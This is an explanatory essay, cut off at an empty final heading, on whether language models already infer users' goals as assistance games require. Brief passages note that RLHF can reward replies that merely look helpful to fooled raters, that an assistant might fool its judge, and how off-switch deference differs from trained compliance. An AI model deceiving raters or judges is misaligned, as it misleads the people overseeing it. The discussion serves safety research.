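# Do language models already reason about a user's goals as an assistance game would require?

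## Assistance games and the question about language models

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an assistant helping a user. The user knows the goal, and the assistant has to work it out from what the user does or says. The assistant earns whatever reward the user earns, so it has no objective except the user's. The model comes from AI safety research, where one old worry is that a powerful machine will pursue a badly stated objective to the letter. The assistant in this game instead starts out unsure what its objective is.

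Developers train large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, in a different way, first to predict text and then to give replies that people rate highly. Still, a model reads a conversation and produces an answer that fits what the user seems to want, and some researchers think this already amounts to playing an assistance game. If they are right, building in a separate account of the user's possible goals would add little. Others think the resemblance is superficial and the model merely guesses. They disagree partly because the debate conflates several claims, and separating those claims requires first defining an assistance game.

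### The game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the definition of an assistance game that most later work uses. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers the reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) that would make a person's recorded behaviour sensible. A robot could learn a person's reward function this way and adopt it as its own, but that plan has two flaws. First, a robot that watched people make coffee in the morning would aim to get coffee for itself, when it should aim for them to have coffee. Second, a person who just makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot less than one who explains the steps and shows it where the spare supplies are.

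Their game consists of:

- a set S of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next state from the present one and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, of which one, θ, is the true one;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the same for both players, where a_H is the human's action and a_R the robot's;
- a prior P₀, the probability of each starting state and each θ before play begins;
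- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn from the prior. θ is the user's goal in a broad sense. For a coding assistant, it could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. θ stays fixed throughout the 2016 game, whereas *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets it change from round to round.

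Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Suppose the person makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot starts with every value of θ equally probable and then sees the person make two staples, it can infer that θ is below 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It then makes 90 staples, because their expected value is 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot's mean for θ is 1/2, so it makes the mixed batch, which is worth 50, compared with an expected 45 for 90 of one kind.

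The person also has reason to adjust. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so somebody working alone would make two staples. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make the mixed batch, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 to send a clearer signal and gains 4.1 from the robot's choice. Both teaching and learning follow from the shared reward, without any rule that requires them.

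### Why a model of the user makes this a decision problem

Games are harder to solve than ordinary decisions because each player's best move depends on the other's strategy. The usual approach is to fix a model of the user in advance. This model is a function π(a | s, θ) that gives the probability of each user action a, in each state s, under each goal θ. The user then becomes part of the assistant's environment, θ is the only unknown, and everything the user does is a noisy signal of it. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single agent acts while part of the state stays hidden.

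Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, had set up assistance this way from the start. In one of their test cases, a user clicks through directories towards a folder, and the assistant, which does not know the destination, offers shortcuts. The assistant keeps a probability for each possible destination and revises it at each click. This distribution over the user's goals is the assistant's belief. Given the user model, the assistant needs only its belief and the current state. It can discard the rest of the history, because the belief already includes all the information the history provides about the goal.

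Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) proved a similar result without fixing the user's behaviour. They imagine a coordinator who writes both players' strategies before the human learns θ. The coordinator also faces a POMDP, and some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the state and the robot's belief. But each of the coordinator's moves has to tell the human what to do under every possible θ. With three human actions and ten possible goals, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible instructions at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to remove that exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Still, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede, nobody can program the human, so an assistant for real people needs some model of how they behave. Even with such a model, choosing what the assistant should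 do can be very hard. Fern and colleagues showed that finding the best assistant is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

### One update, worked through

A user types "clean up the project folder". Suppose only two goals are possible, deleting the old files and archiving them, and that the assistant starts with probability 0.5 on each. The user model supplies the other ingredient. Of users who want the files deleted, 40 in 100 would put it in these words; of users who want them archived, 10 in 100 would. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior probability by the probability of the words under that goal, then rescales so that the results add up to 1:

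- deleting: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20
- archiving: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
- belief in deleting: 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8

The values 0.4 and 0.1 affect the answer only through their ratio, so if the words were half as common under both goals, the answer would still be 0.8. The answer also depends on the prior, and an assistant that started with a probability of 0.2 on deleting would end at 0.5. When the user writes again, 0.8 becomes the new prior and the same step repeats.

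This is inverse planning in its simplest form. The assistant estimates how probable the user's words would be under each candidate goal, then uses those probabilities to infer the goal. The inference can be no better than the user model behind it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who take turns stacking blocks into one of two shapes. The robot models the person as someone who acts alone and never errs. At the decisive moment, one move is the only sensible one for the shape the person wants, but it is also one of two sensible moves for the other shape, so seeing it at most doubles the robot's odds on the right shape. A robot that starts with a probability of 0.3 on the right shape reaches only about 0.46, so it still treats the wrong shape as more likely and completes it. The person has no better move available. With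 the same prior and the same blocks, a robot that expects people to choose moves partly for what they convey can avoid this mistake.

The best action also depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a wrong deletion is permanent and a wrong archive takes the user a minute to fix, archiving may well be better even when the probability that the user wants deletion is 0.8.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

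Developers make a chat assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust a neural network on a very large body of text so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The resulting model continues text, so given the request about the project folder, it may well produce the next line of somebody's email. Conditioning such a model on a conversation means giving it the conversation so far and taking its probabilities for what follows.

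Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant that answers users. It commonly starts with imitation, in which the network learns to reproduce good replies from example conversations. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge replies, the developer typically trains a second model to predict their judgements, and training then adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

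Neither stage requires anyone to write down a set Θ, a prior over it or a rule for updating. If the finished model has a belief about the user's goal, the belief is implicit. The model's outputs or internal activations reflect it, but no part of the design explicitly represents it.

A network could plausibly learn such a belief. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a memoir about a 2019 paper on assistance games by its first author, describes an example from 2017. The human in that project was a simple simulated learner who did not yet know its own reward, so an explicit belief would have been an unwieldy distribution over the learner's own beliefs. The author instead used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and let it track the hidden quantities however it could. On some of the test problems, a conventional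 POMDP solver confirmed after hours of running that the network's behaviour was optimal.

The method did much worse on a bigger problem. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) had an assistant help a simulated person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The best of four versions trained with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm built 7.2% of the target house. Their own system predicts the reward and the person's next actions separately, then uses those predictions to search ahead. It built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from about 200 to 158. They suspect the first method fails because it has to learn to predict the goal and to act on that prediction at the same time, from very noisy feedback.

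Neither result transfers directly to language models. Both groups of networks trained repeatedly on the game's own reward, which depended on the true goal, whereas a language model trains on text and people's ratings. The dispute is over whether that training produces the same competence.

### Four claims in one

To say that a language model already reasons as an assistance game would require is to make four claims:

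1. The model infers the user's goal from the conversation.
2. Its actions use that inference.
3. It acts to learn more about the goal when this pays.
4. It accepts correction because it is uncertain about the goal.

For the project folder, the first would have the model assign a probability of about 0.8 to deleting after it reads the request. Under the second, it would weigh the remaining 0.2 when choosing what to do, so an irreversible act would need more support than a reversible one. Under the third, it would ask "delete or archive?" when the answer is worth more than the bother of asking, a comparison decision theorists call the value of information. Under the fourth, it would stop if the user wrote "wait" halfway through, and it would do so because the message is new evidence about a goal it was never certain of.

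A person can accept some of these claims and deny others. For example, a model might infer that the user may want something archived, but delete it without using that inference because deletion usually followed such requests in its training examples.

An assistant can also infer a user's goal and act on that inference without ever asking questions, and Fern and colleagues deliberately built one that does this. For each possible goal g, it computes Q_g(s, a), the value of action a in state s if g were known for certain. It then picks the action with the highest average value, weighted by its belief about the goal. This calculation assumes that all doubt about the goal will vanish after the next step, so it assigns no value to information, and asking a question is never worthwhile. They expected this shortcut to do well in many settings, since users often reveal their goals quickly through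 their ordinary actions.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives mixed evidence about language models. It adapts the assistance game to conversations, with goals stated in plain language and the same Bayesian update as above after each user message. No one can list every goal a user might have, so the researchers have a language model propose a handful and score how well each fits the conversation. They rely on the model for that part of the inference, but use a separate calculation to decide whether to ask or act. They report that language models left to reason without this calculation asked fewer questions when set to reason harder. One could conclude that language models are adequate at judging what people might mean but bad at judging when to check.

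A model can also defer to a user without reasoning about the user's goals. It may stop on command because its post-training rewarded compliance, in which case it would stop just as readily if it were certain of the goal. In the off-switch game, a small game related to the assistance game, the robot lets a person switch it off because the person may have information it lacks. These two kinds of deference can look identical on any one occasion, but they differ when the model becomes confident, because the second kind depends on uncertainty. The person working with the block-stacking robot, for example, could not correct it once it was too confident in the wrong shape.

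Only the first claim is hard to reject while keeping the others. A model with no belief about the user's goal, not even an implicit one, has nothing to act on or to improve by asking questions, and no uncertainty to give it a reason to defer.

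## The case that predicting a conversation already means inferring the user's goal

The best argument that language models already infer users' goals starts from the fact that people's goals affect what they write. Someone who wants old files deleted will sooner or later type something different from someone who wants them archived, so a model predicts what people type better if it can tell the two apart. If the argument is right, developers don't need to build in a belief about the user, because training on text produces one as a by-product.

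### Why the best predictor averages over goals

Suppose each text comes from a writer with a hidden goal θ, which has prior probability p(θ). A model reads the conversation so far, c, and gives each possible next word w a probability q(w | c). Training charges it −log q(w | c) for the word that actually comes next, so a confident wrong prediction is expensive. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Fix c, and let p(w | c) be how often w really follows it. The average charge is −Σ p(w | c) log q(w | c), summed over words. This equals the entropy of p, which no model can change, plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree. The lowest average charge therefore comes from q(w | c) = p(w | c).
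2. Split that probability by goal: p(w | c) = Σ p(w | c, θ) p(θ | c), summed over goals.
3. By Bayes' rule, p(θ | c) is proportional to p(θ) p(c | θ).

The best predictor therefore averages the predictions for each goal, weighted by the probability of that goal given the conversation. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) contains an early version of the result for neural networks, and Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) give a short proof in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*.

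The weight in step 3 is the same belief about the user's goal that the assistant keeps in an assistance game. For the request to clean up the project folder, the weights were 0.8 on deleting and 0.2 on archiving. If 30 in 100 users who want deletion go on to mention the recycle bin, and 5 in 100 who want an archive do, the best probability for a mention of the bin is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25. A model that ignored the request and kept 0.5 on each goal would predict 0.175, and a model that treated deletion as certain would predict 0.30. These errors add about 0.026 and 0.009 bits per prediction to the average loss, so training slightly penalises both ignoring the evidence and being overconfident about the goal.

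Step 2 holds whatever θ stands for, such as the writer's goal, age or native language. It also doesn't require the network to store the number 0.8 anywhere, since an enormous table with the right probability for every conversation would predict equally well. A defender can answer that no table could hold every conversation, and that the efficient way to predict well across all of them is to track whatever the words depend on. In this example, the belief can also be worked out from the output, because only a belief of 0.8 yields 0.25. But if two goals lead people to write exactly the same things, distinguishing them doesn't improve prediction, even when the user cares a great deal which one the assistant serves.

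Real networks can come close to ideal Bayesian prediction on small problems. Agarwal and colleagues gave transformers, the type of network behind most language models, puzzles too varied to memorise. In one, a hidden rule pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and the network sees some of the pairs and predicts the output for the next input. About 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such rules exist, and training used 100,000 of them. The correct prediction gives equal probability to each output that has not yet appeared, and the network's predictions came within 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) of it in KL divergence. Plain feed-forward networks of matched capacity had errors orders of magnitude larger. *Universal priors* (2026) similarly found that a pretrained transformer came close to the exact Bayesian answer on statistical estimation problems simple enough for that answer to be computed easily.

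### Inferring a task from examples

The best-known application of this idea to language models is to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody trained it to learn from such lists. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the model infers a hidden variable that the examples share.

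"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" describes a simplified source of training text. Each document has a hidden concept θ, drawn from a prior. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. Under a biography concept, for example, the process tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The training text is a mixture of such processes, so to predict the later tokens of a document well, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones. It has to do the same when given a prompt made of examples.

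Inferring the concept is difficult because prompts do not look like the training text. In a biography, "German" rarely leads to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each transition between examples is improbable and can mislead the inference. The proof takes the ratio of each rival concept's likelihood to the true concept's. After n examples, this ratio is exp(n · r), where r is the average log of the probability the rival gives to an example divided by the probability the true concept gives to it. If r settles at a negative value, the ratio shrinks exponentially as n grows. For a rival that makes each example half as probable as the true concept does, the ratio is 1/1,024 after ten examples.

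The main theorem gives a condition under which this happens to every rival, namely that the information in each example that separates the two concepts exceeds the error from the joins. As the number of examples then grows without limit, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one. The theorem assumes that:

- the model fits the training distribution exactly;
- the true concept is one of those that generated the training text;
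- the prior covers every concept, and under the true concept any hidden state can follow any other and any token can appear;
- the token that separates examples is not much more typical of one concept than of another;
- each example starts roughly as training text would after that token.

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work that reaches Bayesian accounts without such restrictive assumptions.

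Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents drawn from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when all the documents came from a single concept or when the transitions were random, which supports the idea that the mixture of concepts produces the ability. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts outside the training mixture, which suggests that models may struggle to infer unusual goals. However, a web-scale corpus covers far more than five concepts, and the survey reports transformers that generalised to kinds of function absent from their training.

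In an assistance game, the "concept" corresponds to the user's goal and the "examples" to the user's messages. The analogy is good, but the theorem is about the single most probable answer after unlimited evidence. An assistant often has only one or two messages, and it also needs the probabilities of the other answers.

### Inferring the writer

A concept in this sense is closer to a topic than to a goal. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, extended the argument to people. He describes text as produced by randomly drawing a person with certain beliefs and desires, then an intention to communicate something that fits them, then the words. A language model trains on the words alone. He claims that current models nonetheless sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations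 influence what the model writes.

Andreas gives the example of an encyclopedia written by three types of author. The first type believes one set of propositions, the second a different set, and the third everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and no label showing the author's type. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each. After the fifth token, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations) identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of the text it generated was of that type. Because the training data was contradictory, the network didn't learn one consistent set of propositions, but its activations within an article encoded the author's type.

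For real text, Andreas draws on other people's experiments. One group trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings, and a single neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Setting that neuron to its highest or lowest value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. The evidence about goals is more limited. On questions chosen because the most common answer online is wrong, a model given a standard prompt answered truthfully about 38% of the time. Attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%.

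These results fit the view that predictors infer things about writers. But Professor Smith answers the questions, and the reviewer writes the review that the network continues. None of these experiments tests whether a model infers the goal of someone asking it for help. Andreas himself describes the results as narrow slices of belief and intention, useful for specific tasks. They also come from models of 2022 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to how often today's models fail.

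### What a choice of words gives away

Users reveal their goals partly through what they leave unsaid. Rational speech act theory, a branch of linguistics, models this with the same Bayesian tools. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build the basic model in three layers:

- A literal listener takes an utterance u at face value and spreads belief over every state it is true of, in proportion to the prior.
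- A speaker who wants to convey θ picks u with probability proportional to exp(α [log L₀(θ | u) − C(u)]). L₀ is the literal listener's belief, C(u) is the effort of saying u, and α sets how strictly the speaker prefers the more useful utterance.
- A pragmatic listener hears u and applies Bayes' rule, with the speaker's probabilities as the likelihood.

Suppose a user wants a summary either trimmed a little or cut to one line, with probability 0.5 each. The user can write "make it shorter", which fits both goals, or "make it one line", which fits only the second. Assume neither message takes any effort to write, and set α to 1. Taken literally, "shorter" leaves each goal at 0.5, while "one line" raises the second to 1. A user who wants one line therefore finds "one line" twice as useful, and writes it with probability 2/3 and "shorter" with probability 1/3. A user who wants a trim always writes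 "shorter". On reading "make it shorter", the pragmatic listener compares 0.5 × 1/3 for one line with 0.5 × 1 for a trim, which normalize to 0.25 and 0.75. A trim is more likely because a user who wanted one line would probably have asked for it.

The prior can outweigh this. If three quarters of users want one line, the same words leave the two goals even at 0.5 each.

The speaker in the second layer is exactly the kind of user model that an assistance game needs, and the third layer is inverse planning with words as the actions. A text predictor could learn the result without carrying out any of the reasoning, because people who write for readers constantly choose their words this way, and the consequences appear later in the same text. If three in four people who write "make it shorter" want a trim, complaints that a one-line summary is too short will follow that phrase more often than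 complaints that a trimmed version is too long. A model that predicts those complaints accurately has in effect learned the 0.75 probability that the user wants a trim.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that if a model has perfectly learned the distribution of its training sentences, one can work out from its probabilities whether one sentence entails another. The proof assumes that the sentences come from speakers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, such as being informative and not wasting words. As *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) explains, these speakers weigh the information in a text against the effort of producing it. A sentence that adds nothing to the one before it is therefore a poor choice for them, which affects how often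 the two occur together. Entailment is very different from a user's goal, but the proof is a clear case in which predicting text well requires sensitivity to why people chose to write it.

### Learning values during the chat

Some people on AI safety forums have directly compared ChatGPT to the robot in an assistance game, with the person who ranks its candidate replies as the human whose reward it learns. Rachel Freedman, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, questioned the comparison. The rankings come from people the developer hires during training, and users cannot rank replies in the same way afterwards. The model's parameters also stay fixed after release, whereas one of the main attractions of an assistance game is that the assistant keeps updating towards its user's values. The reply was that a model can still learn a user's preferences in context, from what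 the user writes during the conversation.

That reply answers the point about fixed parameters. The best assistant in an assistance game also follows a fixed rule, and only its belief about the user's goal changes as the user acts. A network with frozen parameters could play the same role if it turned each conversation into a suitable belief. The reply does not answer Freedman's other point, about whose judgements shaped the network. A chat assistant trained on rankings has learned what the hired raters preferred, which may not be what this user wants.

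Inferring goals from behaviour requires assumptions about people, because the same chess move can come from a player who wants to win and errs or from one who wants to lose. A related argument is that a language model has already absorbed these assumptions from human writing. In one test, GPT-3 was given a story in which the world champion Garry Kasparov made a weak queen move against the computer Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and it answered that he definitely wanted to win. When the opponent was instead his young daughter, whom he hoped to encourage, GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoyment than about winning. The move was the same in both stories, so the difference came from what the model had learned about prize matches and parents.

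Two stories are a weak test, and critics in the same discussion raised better objections. Sentences that explain behaviour by stating a goal are fairly rare in text, and they are often wrong because people describe their own motives badly. One critic suggested using the language model to estimate how probable the behaviour is under each candidate goal, then inverting those probabilities to infer the goal. This is inverse planning with the language model as the user model. It would use the model's knowledge of behaviour, which text describes more reliably than motives. The user model could still be wrong, and Freedman warns that even a slightly wrong model of how people make decisions can lead a system to infer the wrong values.

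Another participant repeated the chess prompts on two versions of GPT-3. The version that OpenAI had trained on human feedback gave the sensible answers, while the original text predictor produced many different continuations, most of them useless for the purpose. The original model may have had the same knowledge about parents and prizes, but prediction alone did not make it answer the question.

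### From the best predictor to an assistant

The derivation describes the ideal predictor for a given source of text. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it does not establish whether any particular kind of network can represent or learn that ideal, and their puzzles are far simpler than conversation. Low prediction error does not show that a network has learned it either, because two models can evidently predict text about equally well and still differ considerably in how well they infer what lies behind it. In one experiment by Xie and colleagues, a 16-layer transformer and an older type of recurrent network had similar losses on fresh documents (1.33 and 1.35), but the transformer inferred the task correctly from examples 85% of the time and the recurrent network 96%. Large models also depart measurably from Bayesian updating. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to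 supply prior probabilities, cites evidence that they violate a condition every Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data carries no information.

The p(θ) in the derivation is how common each goal is among the people who wrote the training text. An assistant's users may have different goals, and then the model starts from the wrong prior.

A more serious gap appears when one asks whose words the model is predicting. A user who writes a second message knows θ, so predicting that message well does call for a belief about θ. A reply is different. Take a transcript in which one person helps another, and let h stand for everything about the helper that affects the reply. The helper has read the conversation c but cannot see the user's goal, so once c and h are fixed, the reply does not depend on θ at all:

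p(reply | c, h, θ) = p(reply | c, h)

The average over the user's goals drops out of the prediction, so the best predictor of a helper's replies has to reproduce the helper's guess about the user, whether that guess is good or bad. If most helpers in the training text take "clean up" to mean "delete" and are often wrong, the ideal predictor takes it that way too. Imitating skilled helpers would pass on skilled inference, but that skill would come from the choice of transcripts. Fiction is an exception, because a novelist knows what every character wants and can write a butler who always guesses correctly. A model that learned from such scenes could come to treat a user's hints as clearer than they are.

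Even a perfect belief about the user doesn't determine which action to take. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 0.8 to the user wanting the files deleted and 0.2 to the user wanting them archived. If those probabilities carry over to its replies, and a developer samples from it, the model deletes the files in four conversations out of five and archives them in the fifth. In an assistance game, the assistant instead compares the outcomes of each action. If a wrong deletion is a loss of 20 to the user and a wrong archive is a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4 for deleting and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for archiving, so the assistant should archive every time.

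Post-training could teach a model to make that comparison, but once developers train for high ratings, the network no longer minimises prediction error, so the proof that its outputs should average over goals no longer applies. The network probably keeps whatever ability to infer goals it already has, because raters tend to prefer replies that suit what the user wanted. The two versions of GPT-3 suggest that post-training can also make such an ability easier to use. Post-training does much less to keep the probabilities accurate, because a rater who sees one confident reply that happens to be right cannot tell whether the model gave the goal behind it a probability of 0.6 or 0.99.

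## The case for representing uncertainty about the user's reward explicitly

Post-training may give a chat assistant a fair idea of what its user wants, but it does little to keep the assistant's probabilities accurate. Several researchers who work on assistance games would therefore add a separate part to the system to represent its belief about what the user wants. They include Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped define assistance games in 2016, and Cassidy Laidlaw and Tan Zhi-Xuan. Russell has argued that these games could be the core of a solution to controlling machines far more intelligent than people.

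Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) write in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that language-model agents often settle on a confident guess about the user early in a conversation and then fail to recover from it. They think this happens because the agents don't reliably track their uncertainty about what the user wants.

Two of the arguments for an explicit belief are about what training rewards, so they would matter even if the belief stayed implicit. The other two are about what people can do with a belief once it is in a usable form.

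### Raters judge how a reply looks

In RLHF, the reward depends on what a person thinks of a reply, which may differ from how well the reply serves the user. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters can be fooled, so training can favour replies that only look helpful. Raters also usually compare conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. A clarifying question does badly in such a comparison because its benefit comes later in the conversation.

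In the request to clean up the project folder, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to the user wanting the files deleted. If raters give 8 points to a reply that does what the user wanted, 2 points to one that doesn't, and 5 points to a question because it gets nothing done, deleting the files earns an average of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, so training favours deleting over asking. If raters instead scored the whole conversation and took off half a point for the extra message, asking would earn 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, and training would teach the assistant to ask even though its belief about the user is the same.

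In an assistance game, the reward depends on the user's true goal, so an assistant gains nothing by fooling the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) compares a reward based on the true goal with one based on judged quality. In the experiment, a small language model was trained to ask questions on behalf of an agent that carries out retail and airline tasks. One version was rewarded when a language model judged its questions to be good. The other was rewarded when the user's answer raised the probability assigned to the true goal. On retail tasks, the kind used in training, both versions raised the agent's success rate from 16.5% to 18.3%. On airline tasks, the version trained on judged quality lowered it from 14.3% to 8.0%, while the version trained on the true goal raised it to 17.3%. The argument predicts this pattern, but there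 were only 50 airline tasks, so the drop amounts to about three tasks.

Even if the pattern is real, it is mainly evidence against a particular training reward. Developers could score whole conversations, or score replies against a known goal, without giving the assistant an explicit belief about the user's reward.

### Why a predictor gains nothing by asking

Pretraining uses existing text, so the model's prediction for the helper's turn doesn't change the user's next message. The model therefore gets no credit for a question that would have revealed the user's goal. It learns to ask about as often as the helpers in its data did, whether or not they asked at the right times.

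In an assistance game, by contrast, the assistant's question affects what the user says next, and a more informative answer leads to a higher reward later.

But chat assistants are no longer trained only to predict text, and any reinforcement learning over several turns can reward a well-timed question. So the argument shows that prediction alone isn't enough, but it leaves open whether the assistant also needs an explicit belief about the user's reward or only needs to be trained on an assistance game. The best evidence on this question comes from AssistanceZero.

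### Building a house without seeing the plan

In AssistanceZero's version of Minecraft, a person and an assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (air counts as one). At each step, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any moment. The goal θ is a complete house from a collection that people built in Minecraft. Both players earn 1 point when an action brings the building one block closer to θ and lose 1 point when an action takes it one block further away.

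Earlier experiments with assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. Here there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰, but houses are regular enough that a person's first moves reveal a lot about the goal. Some kinds of help also need little knowledge of the goal. The assistant can dig out a foundation as soon as the person has outlined it, but it needs more specific information to add the final decorations.

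A neural network reads the history of play and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each block type at each position in the finished house, which serves as the belief about θ;
- a probability for each action the person might take next;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- a probability for each action the assistant itself might take.

During training, the true house is available, and the network's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the correct blocks. As with text prediction, the true posterior probabilities give the lowest average loss. The network thus learns from examples to update its belief, without applying Bayes' rule as a formula. Because it predicts each position separately, it cannot represent dependencies between blocks, such as walls that are either all brick or all wood. This doesn't matter when scoring a single block. If the network gives stone a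 probability of 0.7 at an empty position, placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At a probability of 0.4, it would lose 0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better to wait.

The assistant plans with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many sequences of moves in simulation. AlphaZero, the program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level, used the same method, but it knew the rules and the score. The assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor what its own actions are worth, so it uses the network's predictions instead:

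1. It picks an action for itself that looks promising or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws the person's action from the predicted probabilities.
3. It calculates the reward of both actions, averaged over its belief about the house.
4. It adds both actions to the history and runs the network again, which updates the belief.
5. When it reaches a history it hasn't tried before, it adds the network's estimate of future reward and uses the total to update its estimates for the earlier actions.

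After many such simulations, the assistant favours the action it tried most often, and training adjusts the network's action probabilities to match. Because of step 4, the search can in principle assign value to an action that leads the person to reveal more about the house.

### What the Minecraft results support

Model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour directly from reward without planning ahead, built only 7.2% of the house, against AssistanceZero's 27%. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried training the model-free assistant to predict the goal as a side task. With otherwise the same design as the best version, it built only 2.8%, so predicting the goal wasn't enough. AssistanceZero also used its prediction to plan, which seems to explain why it did better.

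Another of their tests supports the opposing view. When they switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, the assistant did just as well, building 27.3% of the house. The explicit belief helped to train the assistant, but once trained, it could go straight from the history to an action, much as a language model does, without consulting that belief.

They also built two assistants by imitation. For the first, they generated 10,000 building sessions with a simulated person, removed the information about the goal, and trained a network to predict the person's actions. This resembles an autocomplete tool for code, which acts only when it is confident about what the user will do next. For the second, they trained the same network further to copy an expert human helper. With a simulated user who needed 245 actions to build alone, the assistants performed as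 follows:

| Assistant | User's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation of a helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

This is a weaker test of imitation than it looks, because the recordings of the expert helper covered only nine sessions, while AssistanceZero could practise against a simulator for as long as training lasted. The comparison also included no RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and that it is unclear how a rater would compare a step left with a step up.

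The study with real people is more convincing. Sixteen participants each built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation assistant and with an expert human helper, in varied order after a practice round. None of the helpers, including the human, had seen the houses before. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. In one session, AssistanceZero built the walls one block too high, then helped remove the extra blocks after the participant broke one.

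Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a language model in a similar game. The actions are messages, and the goals come from a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model plays a user with one of these tasks, and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. For a coding assistant, the goal could be to pass a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, which would give the assistant a reason to find bugs the user hasn't noticed. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, because the judge knows the real task. It might still fool the judge, though, and Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that it would have less incentive to deceive.

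The sketch includes no separate belief about the task. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a similar method that removes details from each request and uses a judge and a simulated user with limited patience. It also trains the assistant directly. If this approach works well, it will support assistance games as a source of rewards but weaken the case for an explicit belief. Model-free training failed in Minecraft, which suggests this approach may not work, but those networks started from scratch, while a language model has already learned a great deal about what people want.

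### A belief that people can read

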